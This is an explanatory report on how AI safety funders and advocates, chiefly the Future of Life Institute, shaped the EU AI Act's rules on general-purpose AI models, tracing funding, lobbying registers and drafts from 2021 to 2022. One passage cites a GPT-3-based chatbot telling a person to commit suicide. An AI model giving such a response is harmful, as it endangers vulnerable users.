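# How AI safety funders and advocates influenced the EU's rules on general-purpose AI

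## How the EU makes and applies its AI rules, and what counts as influence

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The proposal covered AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants, but not general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The final law devotes a chapter to them. Organisations worried about catastrophic risk from AI, funded largely by a few technology fortunes, lobbied for that change. People with ties to the same circles later helped draft the law's detailed guidance and took seats on the bodies that apply it.

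People disagree about how much difference these groups made. Judging this requires knowing who writes the text at each stage of EU lawmaking, and what evidence would show that a lobby group, rather than a government or a news event, caused a change in it.

### From proposal to law

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, as most EU laws do. The Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes how the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text, which the Parliament and the Council then negotiate and adopt jointly. Voters elect the Parliament, and the Council consists of ministers from the member states.

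Outside groups can first try to influence a law before the Commission proposes it. The Commission usually holds a public consultation, and its officials meet companies, charities and academics while they draft. This stage matters to lobbyists because the Parliament and the Council amend the Commission's text rather than write their own. Written submissions are useful for tracing influence later because they carry a date and an author.

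The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) lists three levels of work in the Council: working parties, the committee of member states' ambassadors (Coreper) and the ministers themselves. Most of the drafting happens in the working parties. The country holding the six-month rotating presidency chairs them, according to a trade federation's guide, EFFC's *Co-decision ordinary legislative procedure*. The presidency also writes the compromise texts, which it redrafts and circulates until enough governments can accept one. The result is a "general approach", the Council's common position. A group that wants a new definition in the law can therefore try to persuade the presidency's officials, or a national ministry that will raise the point in the working party. Much of this happens in meetings and emails that never become public, though presidency texts often leak and the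 Council sometimes releases them. The Council reached its general approach on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, an information service on EU affairs.

The Parliament gives each proposal to a lead committee. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* explains that this committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's report and speaks for the institution on the file. The other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the file. The AI Act had two co-rapporteurs because two committees shared it. Lobbyists of every kind send these members drafted amendments, which members sometimes submit word for word. The Parliament is the easiest of the institutions to study because amendments are public and carry their signatories' names, though the names don't show who wrote the text. The full Parliament endorsed its position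 on the AI Act on 14 June 2023.

The Council, the Parliament and the Commission then negotiate in trilogues, which the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about* defines as informal joint meetings, sometimes among officials on technical points and sometimes among politicians. Each institution still has to approve the outcome under its own rules, but in practice the deal usually becomes law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that the Parliament and the Council settled 86% of proposals at first reading in the 2019–2024 term, and links the high share to their ability to reach agreement in trilogue. The same briefing notes that Parliament's negotiators originally did not have to report back to their committees. Outsiders cannot attend, so they work through the negotiators they know and whatever drafts reach them. As a result, the public record is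 thinnest for the stage when negotiators make the last hard choices. The AI Act's negotiators reached their deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May.

Lobbying continues after the vote because a law of this kind leaves many details to be settled. The Commission writes guidelines, oversees codes of practice, and can amend some technical details by itself through "delegated acts". Its AI Office could consult civil society organisations and other experts when a code is drawn up, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116*). Outsiders take part at this stage by invitation or appointment, so assessing their influence means looking at whom the Commission picked rather than who lobbied.

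### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by the risk of their use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe four levels: banned uses, high-risk uses that carry most of the obligations, uses with transparency duties only, and everything else. They also explain that general-purpose AI fits this scheme badly because a system's level depends on its purpose, and a single model can draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions. Lawmakers who wanted to cover such models had to add rules for the model itself, whatever its later use.

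The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act distinguishes the model from a "general-purpose AI system" built on it. ChatGPT is such a system, built on GPT models.

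Every provider of such a model has the duties on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- keep technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
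- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models that carry systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and it triggers a second, heavier set of duties. A model meets the test if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the law uses training compute as a proxy. Under paragraph 2 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers) in total.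 A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The threshold was set in the 2023 negotiations.

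According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model is above the threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold is therefore less decisive than it may seem, which gives more influence to the people who advise on capabilities.

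Once a model falls into the systemic-risk class, Article 55 adds four duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) tabulates:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

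These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information or access to a model, require risk mitigation, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The Digital Omnibus (formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 to 55.

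The account of how outsiders gained a role involves the AI Office, the Code of Practice, the advisory forum and the scientific panel. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and in law a reference to it is a reference to the Commission. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which is based on Article 56, is a voluntary text that providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. Providers who decline must show this by other adequate means. According to the European Commission's *Article 67* page, the advisory forum gives the Commission and the member states' AI Board advice from a balanced mix of industry, civil society and academia. The scientific panel of Article 68 is a group of 60 independent experts who, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on classifying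 and evaluating models.

### The communities behind the advocacy

The AI safety community is a loose name for the researchers, advocates and funders whose main concern is catastrophic or extreme risk from advanced AI. Typical worries are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. One organisation in this community, the Future of Life Institute, argued during the trilogues that the Act's category of general-purpose AI systems should include foundation models and generative AI, as Gstrein and colleagues record. ("Foundation model" was an earlier name for much the same thing as a general-purpose model.)

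Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Its members give to causes such as global health and animal welfare, and some of its donors and members prioritize catastrophic risk from AI. The movement overlaps considerably with the AI safety community in people and funding, but many AI safety researchers have never called themselves effective altruists.

Rights groups approach AI through fundamental rights, discrimination, privacy and consumer protection. European Digital Rights, a network of such groups, was among the critics who thought the Commission had treated AI too much as a product safety issue and paid too little attention to the people AI systems affect.

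These two camps often disagreed on priorities, since a compute threshold catches only the largest models and does nothing about a small hiring tool that discriminates. But both had a reason to want duties on the developers of large models, because every product built on a flawed model may inherit the flaw, whether that is a bias against some applicants or a tendency to explain how to culture a pathogen. The legal definition of systemic risk reflects both camps' concerns, covering public health and security as well as fundamental rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise includes weapons and loss of control alongside discrimination and disinformation among the risks. This overlap makes it harder to assign credit, because the adopted text cannot show which camp influenced lawmakers when both asked for the same thing.

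### Four tests of influence

Political scientists have long found lobbying influence hard to define and measure. *Studying preference attainment using spatial models* describes it as the "Higgs boson" of social research, with tens of competing definitions. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, identifies three methods: tracing the process step by step, asking participants who had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted ("preference attainment"). He finds shortcomings in all three but warns against exaggerating the difficulty. A sensible response is to combine methods, as Rasmussen did in a thesis on four legislative files in the European Parliament, using EU documents and 144 interviews.

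For the AI Act, four tests put these methods to work:

1. The group asked for the change before the change appeared in an official text.
2. The adopted text matches the request.
3. People inside the negotiation credit the group.
4. No other actor or event explains the change as well.

A match in wording proves little, as an invented case shows. Suppose a cyclists' association writes to the Parliament in March and asks that every new lorry carry "a side camera with a 180-degree view". In November the law requires this in the same words, and the association tells its donors that it changed European law. A researcher then finds that a national ministry had circulated the phrase in January, and that both the ministry and the association had copied it from an international technical standard. A widely reported accident in June had also made some rule on cameras almost certain. The letter passes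 the tests of timing and wording but may have made no difference. An email from the rapporteur's office thanking the association for a point that nobody else had raised would be much stronger evidence that the letter mattered.

Comparing a group's requests with the final text can also understate its influence. A group may ask for a strict rule and get a weak one, but without its campaign there might have been no rule at all. If a group quietly gets an amendment dropped, the final text won't show it. Insiders' accounts of who had influence help in such cases, but they should be read with some caution, because lobbyists have reason to overstate their influence to impress donors, and officials have reason to understate it to appear independent.

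The hardest part of showing influence is ruling out other explanations, and the main one is ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January. They describe EU legislators as surprised by its popularity, and regard the Parliament's text of June 2023 as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. Anyone who credits a lobby group with a change in 2023 has to explain why ChatGPT would not have led to it anyway. That objection has little force for 2021 and 2022, because the Council settled its general approach six days after ChatGPT appeared, so whatever that text contained on general-purpose AI must have had other causes.

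### Money, belief and instruction

Much of the argument about the AI safety community is about money, and people often confuse claims that need different evidence. A funding tie means that one party paid another. This can be established from grant databases, annual accounts and the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their spending, staff and funding. A shared belief means that both parties hold the same view, which their publications can show. An instruction means that the funder told the recipient what to say or do, and proving it would require a contract, a message or a witness.

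None of these follows from the others. A foundation that worries about engineered pandemics will look for researchers who already share the worry, so its grant reflects existing agreement. The same is true of a company that pays a trade association or a foundation that supports a privacy group. A past grant or a past job with a grantee also does not show that an official or expert takes orders from anyone.

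Donors can still shift a debate a great deal without giving any instructions, by choosing which of several sincerely held positions to fund. Their funding determines which views have full-time staff in Brussels, who can answer a consultation with forty pages of legal drafting, and who is still taking part three years later.

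## Who paid for AI safety advocacy in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute is an American charity that makes grants, runs public campaigns and lobbies governments about the dangers of powerful technologies. *EU-KI-Gesetz* (Lobbyregister, 2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists the regulation of general-purpose models as the institute's declared aim for the AI Act. Tax filings and audited accounts document its finances well from 2014 to 2025.

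### The Future of Life Institute and its donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, founded the Institute in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others, according to a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The Institute was small for its first seven years. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on an American website about advocacy groups, lists yearly revenues that add up to about $13.5 million for 2014 to 2020. In 2020 the Institute took in only $482,479. Its donors have included the Musk Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge, an effective altruism group.

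In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites Politico. The Institute's revenue for all of 2021 was lower, at $549.5 million, probably because the coins lost value before the Institute sold them. On either figure, the Institute received at least forty times as much in 2021 as in the previous seven years combined. Its spending rose from $468,809 in 2020 to $16.1 million in 2021.

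Press coverage has nevertheless tended to associate the Institute with Elon Musk. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article about the AI Act, called it a lobbying group backed by Musk. He did back it, but whatever he gave before 2021 was part of that $13.5 million, which is about 2% of the reported value of Buterin's gift.

The big funders associated with effective altruism also gave much less than Buterin. The EA Forum page lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, roughly 0.3% of Buterin's contribution, and about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly Tallinn's money. Anyone who argues that Open Philanthropy steered EU policy through the Institute has to explain how it did so with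 such a small share of the money.

The Future of Life Institute says on its website that Buterin is its largest donor by far and has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It says that donors do not influence its positions, except for Tallinn, who has sat on its board since the beginning. It also says that it takes no donations from Big Tech or from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area. Tallinn's board seat clearly links a donor to the Institute's policy, whereas Buterin's only link is his donation. The claim that Buterin has no role comes from the Institute itself.

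### Where Buterin's money went

The Future of Life Institute had assets of $537 million at the end of 2021. Its *Statements of Financial Position* put them at $11.8 million a year later and $1.8 million at the end of 2023. According to InfluenceWatch, relying on the Institute's entry in the EU Transparency Register, most of the gift became an endowment. Some other body must have been holding that endowment, since the Institute's balance sheet no longer contained anything of that size.

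The Lightcone Foundation appears to have been the Future of Life Institute's main funder in 2025. The Institute's *Financial Statements* for that year record grants of $45,197,838 from Lightcone, and the auditors note that a single donor supplied 99% of the year's income. They list Lightcone as a related party because the Institute's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. However, the Institute's finance page describes 2025 as a year of limited fundraising, in which "our funds functioning as an endowment" covered the difference between income and spending. Both descriptions could be accurate if the Institute regards Lightcone's money as its own endowment, in which case most of the $45 million probably came from Buterin's gift. This is an inference, because the accounts do not give the source of Lightcone's money.

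The inference is stronger for 2023, when the decisive negotiations on the AI Act took place. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show that it spent $16.3 million that year on an income of $5.1 million, and that its net assets fell from $11.6 million to $1.2 million. Before Buterin's gift it had owned only $2.4 million in total, so the savings it spent in 2023 were almost certainly the part of his donation that it still held itself.

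### What the Institute spent it on

The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes its policy team's methods as "research and advocacy". The accounts break its worldwide spending down by type, here in millions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | 4.9 | 21.1 | 45.2 |
| Total spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| Grants to other charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
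| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

Grants were the Institute's largest expense every year, so it is a funder at least as much as a lobby group. Its total spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and its marketing spending grew sixfold in two years, but by then the Parliament and the Council had already adopted the Act. The $46 million it spent in 2025 could have affected the Code of Practice or the Digital Omnibus, but not the earlier decision to cover general-purpose models. The relevant budgets for that decision are those of 2021 to 2023, which were about $16 million in both 2021 and 2023.

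It is hard to say how much of this went to Brussels, because the accounts sort costs by type, not country, and the same staff and consultants may work on Washington, the United Nations and the EU. The Institute's executive director also sits on the board of a separate non-profit, Future of Life Europe, and the accounts give no figure for its budget. The American charity's whole payroll in 2023 was $2.6 million, so it can't have spent more than that on its own Brussels employees, though it could also have paid outside advisers from other budget lines.

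Some of the money paid for public information. Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) lists artificialintelligenceact.eu among the Institute's websites. The site lets readers browse the Act article by article, and the Institute also publishes a newsletter on the law. These are unusual lobbying expenses, if they count as lobbying at all, because both are useful to people with no interest in the Institute's agenda, such as a compliance lawyer at a software company or a national ministry official looking up a definition. Such readers may never form a view on catastrophic risk, but the Institute gains a reputation as a reliable source on the law, which helps when its staff ask for a meeting. Some visitors could also mistake the site for an official one, since its web address does not contain the Institute's name.

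### The Future Society and a small circle of donors

The Institute's grants also reached other groups that lobby in Brussels. The Future Society, a non-profit with its head office in Boston, works on AI governance and joined the Transparency Register in September 2018, well before Buterin's gift. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a page on a website that republishes data from the register, gives its budget for 2023 as €1,990,992 and names five major contributors:

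| Donor | Amount in 2023 | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

The Future Society also runs an annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, sponsored by foundations, law firms, companies and others. The organization says each sponsorship package equals about 1% of its budget and all of them together make up 10% to 12.5% of its yearly revenue.

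The Future Society used this money to employ four people who spent part of their time on EU policy, the equivalent of two full-time posts. They organised workshops and roundtables and wrote memos on general-purpose AI, the new AI Office and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's eye. They also met senior people in the Commission. LobbyFacts lists five such meetings about the AI Act between October 2023 and June 2024, three of them in the ten weeks before the political deal of 9 December 2023. Werner Stengg represented the Commission in four of the five. LobbyFacts lists him under Vice-President Věra Jourová's private office for his two meetings in 2023 and under Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager's for his two in 2024.

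These entries show that Buterin gave to the Institute, the Institute gave €365,000 to The Future Society, and people at The Future Society discussed the AI Act with the Commission while negotiators were settling it. They do not show that the Institute's grant paid for those meetings, because the grant's entry gives an amount but no purpose. The Future Society states in the register that it represents only its own interests. More than four-fifths of its budget came from other sources, and it could probably have held the five meetings, four of them online, without the Institute's grant.

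This reliance on a few rich donors goes back to the origins of the AI safety community. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Schiff and Siméon Campos, who founded the French AI safety organisation SaferAI, traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. A few private donors supported the early work, with the investor Peter Thiel as lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Thiel became the company's first investor. He therefore funded both early AI safety work and the technology that worried the community. Campos and Schiff describe the sector as an elite-led project, unlike mass movements such as those on climate change or animal welfare, and argue that this affects its fundraising and policy work. A movement with few small donors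 depends more on its large ones, and few people can withdraw their support when they dislike what it does.

Funders can also pay for staff instead of campaigns. In Washington, Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. The institute pays the salaries of technology fellows in the offices of influential senators. A fellowship gives the legislator free expertise and the fellow a career in government. It also places someone chosen by the funder's programme among the staff who draft amendments. Such a scheme would be hard to spot in a lobbying register, because the fellow works for the institution rather than lobbying it.

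### How the sums compare with industry money

Technology companies spend far more in Brussels than AI safety funders do. *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a paper by von Eynern and Schnock from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, puts the industry's lobbying spending there at €97 million in 2021 and €151 million in 2025. Von Eynern and Schnock are critical of the industry, and their figures link back to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

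An exact comparison with the technology industry's EU spending is not possible, because the AI safety groups do not publish a matching figure. The Future of Life Institute's entire worldwide budget, including grants, gives an upper limit on what it could have spent in Brussels. In 2021 that budget was $16.1 million, or about €13.6 million at $1.18 to the euro, and the industry's EU spending was seven times as much. By 2025 the budget was $46.2 million, or about €39 million, and the ratio had fallen to just under four. Excluding the Institute's grants to other charities, the 2025 ratio was about nine. The real gap in Brussels was wider, since the Institute also works in the United States and at the United Nations.

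The industry's total covers lobbying on every digital law, including the rules on data protection, online platforms and competition, so only part of it went on AI. The AI safety groups could put most of their effort into one chapter of one law. Two people working full-time on the definition of a general-purpose model may achieve more than a much larger team with a dozen files to cover. Spending is still a fair measure of access. According to von Eynern and Schnock, technology lobbyists met Commission representatives slightly more than once a day on average in the first half of 2025, and members of the European Parliament almost twice a day, while The Future Society's five meetings were spread over nine months.

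Companies also pay for research and events at think tanks. The Dutch news outlet Follow the Money found that at least €115 million of about €350 million in funding for Brussels think tanks came from American sources, according to a summary by The Good Lobby (2025), a non-profit that promotes fairer lobbying. Google, Microsoft and Meta together gave more than €7 million to leading think tanks in 2023. That is three and a half times The Future Society's budget that year, and about as much as the Future of Life Institute spent worldwide, excluding grants.

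The Good Lobby describes the American money as coming mainly from large technology companies, but its own numbers do not support this. If the two sums cover the same period, the three companies gave about 6% of the €115 million, and foundations or other donors must have given most of the rest. The big AI safety donors are also foundations and wealthy individuals, and their money reaches Brussels mostly through American charities, so a worry about American philanthropy in EU policy applies to them as much as to the Gates fortune, which the summary does mention.

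Rights groups also have donors. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from several foundations and gives it to digital rights and social justice organisations, which it wants to lobby, bring court cases, gather evidence and run campaigns. Its *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society on the enforcement* introduces a report that the fund commissioned from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a human rights organisation, on how advocates and donors could influence enforcement of the Act. The fund's priorities include a tight ban on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places, and narrow exemptions for national security and migration. It also wants the systemic risks that products like ChatGPT pose to society addressed, so philanthropic money supported pressure on general-purpose AI from both AI safety groups and rights groups.

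### What the registers leave out

More than 17,000 organisations have signed up to the EU's Transparency Register. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an article for Transparency International EU, calls the register an essential tool for tracking lobbying, but it has a large gap in its information on AI safety groups' spending. According to LobbyFacts, organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to give a lobbying budget since 20 September 2021. The Commission had proposed the AI Act five months earlier, so this rule applied for nearly all of the negotiations. Companies must still estimate what they spend on lobbying, while charities need only publish their total budget and main sources of funds.

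Even the total income reported in the Transparency Register can mislead. InfluenceWatch, drawing on the register, puts the Future of Life Institute's 2023 income at $624,714, of which one individual gave $600,000. The audited accounts show contributions of $4,874,714. The difference is exactly the $4,250,000 that the auditors record as donated investments, so the register entry apparently counted only cash and left out 87% of the total. The omission may not have been deliberate, but anyone who relied on the register would have thought the Institute's income was about an eighth of the real figure.

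The register often lists an intermediary instead of the original donor. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages charitable accounts for wealthy people, so listing it as the source of €377,000 does not identify whose money it was. The register gives only a company name, DALHAP Investments Limited, for The Future Society's largest contributor in 2023. Germany's register has the same weakness. It shows that Lightcone gave about €38.46 million of the Institute's €38.49 million in donations for 2025, but not who funded Lightcone. The Institute's audited accounts, which are attached to the entry, are much more informative.

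Declared lobbying figures also depend on what an organisation counts as lobbying. In Germany, the Institute reported that it spent zero euros and had zero full-time staff representing its interests in 2025. Yet the same entry lists three people who directly represent its interests, including Tegmark, and describes meetings with members of the Bundestag. In another entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), the Institute declared that it wanted the Code of Practice to require independent third-party testing. The Institute was clearly active on the subject, so it probably reported zero because it judged the cost in Germany to be negligible or attributed it to other work.

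The list of published meetings is also incomplete. LobbyFacts takes it from the Commission's websites, which cover meetings with commissioners, members of their private offices and directors-general (the most senior civil servants). The Commission does not routinely publish meetings with lower-ranking staff, who do most of the drafting and would have the most use for a detailed memo on the definition of a general-purpose model.

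## 2021 to 2022: bringing general-purpose AI into the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated an AI system according to its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider states in its instructions and sales material. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, so a company selling it had a long list of duties, while a company selling a large language model with no stated use had almost none. Another company that built the model into a hiring tool became the provider of a high-risk system and had to meet the requirements, including those on training data it had never seen. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares fitting general-purpose systems into this scheme to putting a square peg in a round hole.

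OpenAI had already released one such system in 2020: GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and answer questions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, used GPT-3 as an example in *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?*, so the AI safety community was not alone in seeing the problem.

### What the Institute asked for in 2021

The Future of Life Institute had commented on the Commission's plans before the proposal came out, but it had no EU staff until it hired Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk in 2021. They began work in Brussels in May, and the institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August.

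The paper argued that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3. It therefore asked for a "complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses", along with foreseeable misuses, as quoted in a student's note on the paper, *Brakel2021FLIPosition*. As an example, Eryk (2021) wrote in the Institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* that the proposal would regulate an AI system that assesses students, but not biased recommendations the same system makes in teaching materials. The Institute also told *Wired* in 2021 that excluding general systems would let "increasingly transformative technologies" escape scrutiny.

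The paper made about ten recommendations. According to a second student note, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, one of them would have let the planned European AI Board change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", with advice from a group of experts. That was a lot of power for an advisory board, and lawmakers did not grant it. The paper also recommended a much wider ban on manipulative AI.

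According to Biometric Update's *Threat of AI taking over hasn’t gone anywhere*, a trade-press summary, Politico reported in September 2021 that the Institute's wealthy backers had made Europe their plan B after looking at American political leadership and the dominance of technology firms. Jaan Tallinn told Politico that humans were defenceless against a possible "singularity", the point at which machines escape human control. The Institute's formal submission, by contrast, dealt with risk assessments, biased text and the rights of people affected by AI systems.

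### The Slovenian draft: a named category with no duties

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles and received them from 18 member states. On 29 November it circulated a partial redraft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which introduced general-purpose AI systems into the negotiation as a separate category in order to exempt them. The text specified that such a system has no intended purpose in the legal sense, and that selling or using one should not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements.

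The new Article 52a put the duties on whoever gave a general-purpose system a purpose. A company would count as the provider if it sold such a system under its own name for a high-risk use or integrated one into a high-risk product, whether or not the software was open source. *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, by scholars at the Brussels Privacy Hub, interpreted the draft as excluding general-purpose systems from the law.

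In practice, the Slovenian text changed little for a company like OpenAI, which already had few duties under the original proposal. But the original had simply left out general-purpose AI systems, while the Slovenian text explicitly exempted them. This gave anyone who wanted these systems covered a specific article to oppose and a definition they could reuse.

### How the Institute described its strategy

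On 31 January 2022, Brakel and Uuk took questions on the EA Forum, mainly to attract applicants for a third EU post. They wrote in *AMA* that the first of their two European priorities was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and the second was a treaty on autonomous weapons. They had chosen to work on the AI Act because it was the first such law by a major regulator and could lead other regulators to take a similar approach.

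They said they worked mainly with the EU institutions on the AI Act, while their weapons campaign focused on national capitals. But they had also approached several governments, including those of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France. They pointed out that France held the Council presidency and that Czechia and Sweden would follow. The presidency writes the compromise texts, so approaching governments that would hold it was a sensible use of a very small team's time. They thought the biggest bottleneck was that very few people in Brussels worked on the issues that interested them.

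One questioner asked about the chances of changing the proposal at all. He cited Rauh's study of 2,200 Commission proposals, which suggested that one from the department behind the AI Act had a 40% to 55% chance of passing unchanged. Brakel and Uuk sent him further answers privately.

Another asked whether people working on bias and discrimination were willing to cooperate. A common objection to the AI safety community is that its concern with future systems distracts lawmakers from harms people already suffer. One of the two replied that the Institute coordinated with other technology NGOs in Brussels and had backed a statement by European Digital Rights (EDRi). Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* attributes the statement to 114 civil society organisations, which asked lawmakers to put fundamental rights at the centre of the Act. They also asked for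 wider bans on social scoring and remote biometric identification, neither of which has much to do with catastrophic risk.

The same reply acknowledged some polarisation online but argued that work on present and future harms could be done together. It added that many people in Brussels were unaware of long-term AI risks but generally receptive. Uuk and Brakel also appealed to people worried about discrimination by pointing out that products inherit the biases of the model they are built on.

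The Institute's later papers relied heavily on that argument. Its May 2022 paper on general-purpose AI never mentions extinction or catastrophe. It cites GPT-3's anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told someone to commit suicide. A critic could accuse the Institute of hiding its main concern from lawmakers, although Brakel and Uuk had stated it on a public website. The arguments about present harms were also valid in themselves, and rights groups were making similar ones. The charge of distraction looks weak on the evidence from these two years, because the Institute supported demands about present harms and did not ask anyone to drop them.

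### The hearing of March 2022

The Parliament held a hearing on the Act on 21 March 2022. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, spoke by video link. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes this as the Institute's first appearance there. Tegmark asked for general-purpose systems to comply with Article 15, the proposal's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He argued that exempting them would shift liability from the American or Chinese companies that own the systems to the European companies that use them.

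Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke on the second panel. He said that many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling", and that it made more sense to test a system once, at the large vendor, than repeatedly at many smaller European firms. Russell was not fully independent of the Future of Life Institute. Its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* names the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded, as one of the groups the Institute consulted closely when it developed its position.

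Other speakers had no such link. Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, compared general-purpose systems to chemicals, whose manufacturers bear some responsibility even though they may not know what customers will do with them. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, said that the Act was written for one system with one risk and one user, which was not how the market worked. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two co-rapporteurs, wanted the Act to have "as few exclusions as possible".

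The newsletter also lists Sarah Chander of EDRi among those who agreed. In the remark it quotes, however, she calls for duties on organisations that deploy high-risk systems, including a published assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. This is compatible with regulating developers but is a different demand.

The same month, the Future of Life Institute published *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which contained legal text that a member of Parliament or an official could copy. It proposed a definition of general-purpose AI systems and three new articles, numbered 4a to 4c. The paper noted that Axel Voss, a German conservative member, had already suggested a version of the definition in a draft opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee. It credited ALLAI with the argument that excluding these systems would leave the whole burden on downstream companies.

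In May the Institute held a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor who had written an expert opinion on the Act earlier that year for the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body. Uuk explained what general-purpose systems were and presented concrete proposals. Assistants often draft their members' amendments, so they were a good audience, but they had no say over the text France was writing in the Council.

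### The French draft: duties for developers

France circulated its text on 13 May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) replaced the Slovenian Article 52a with three articles, numbered 4a to 4c. National officials discussed them four days later, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

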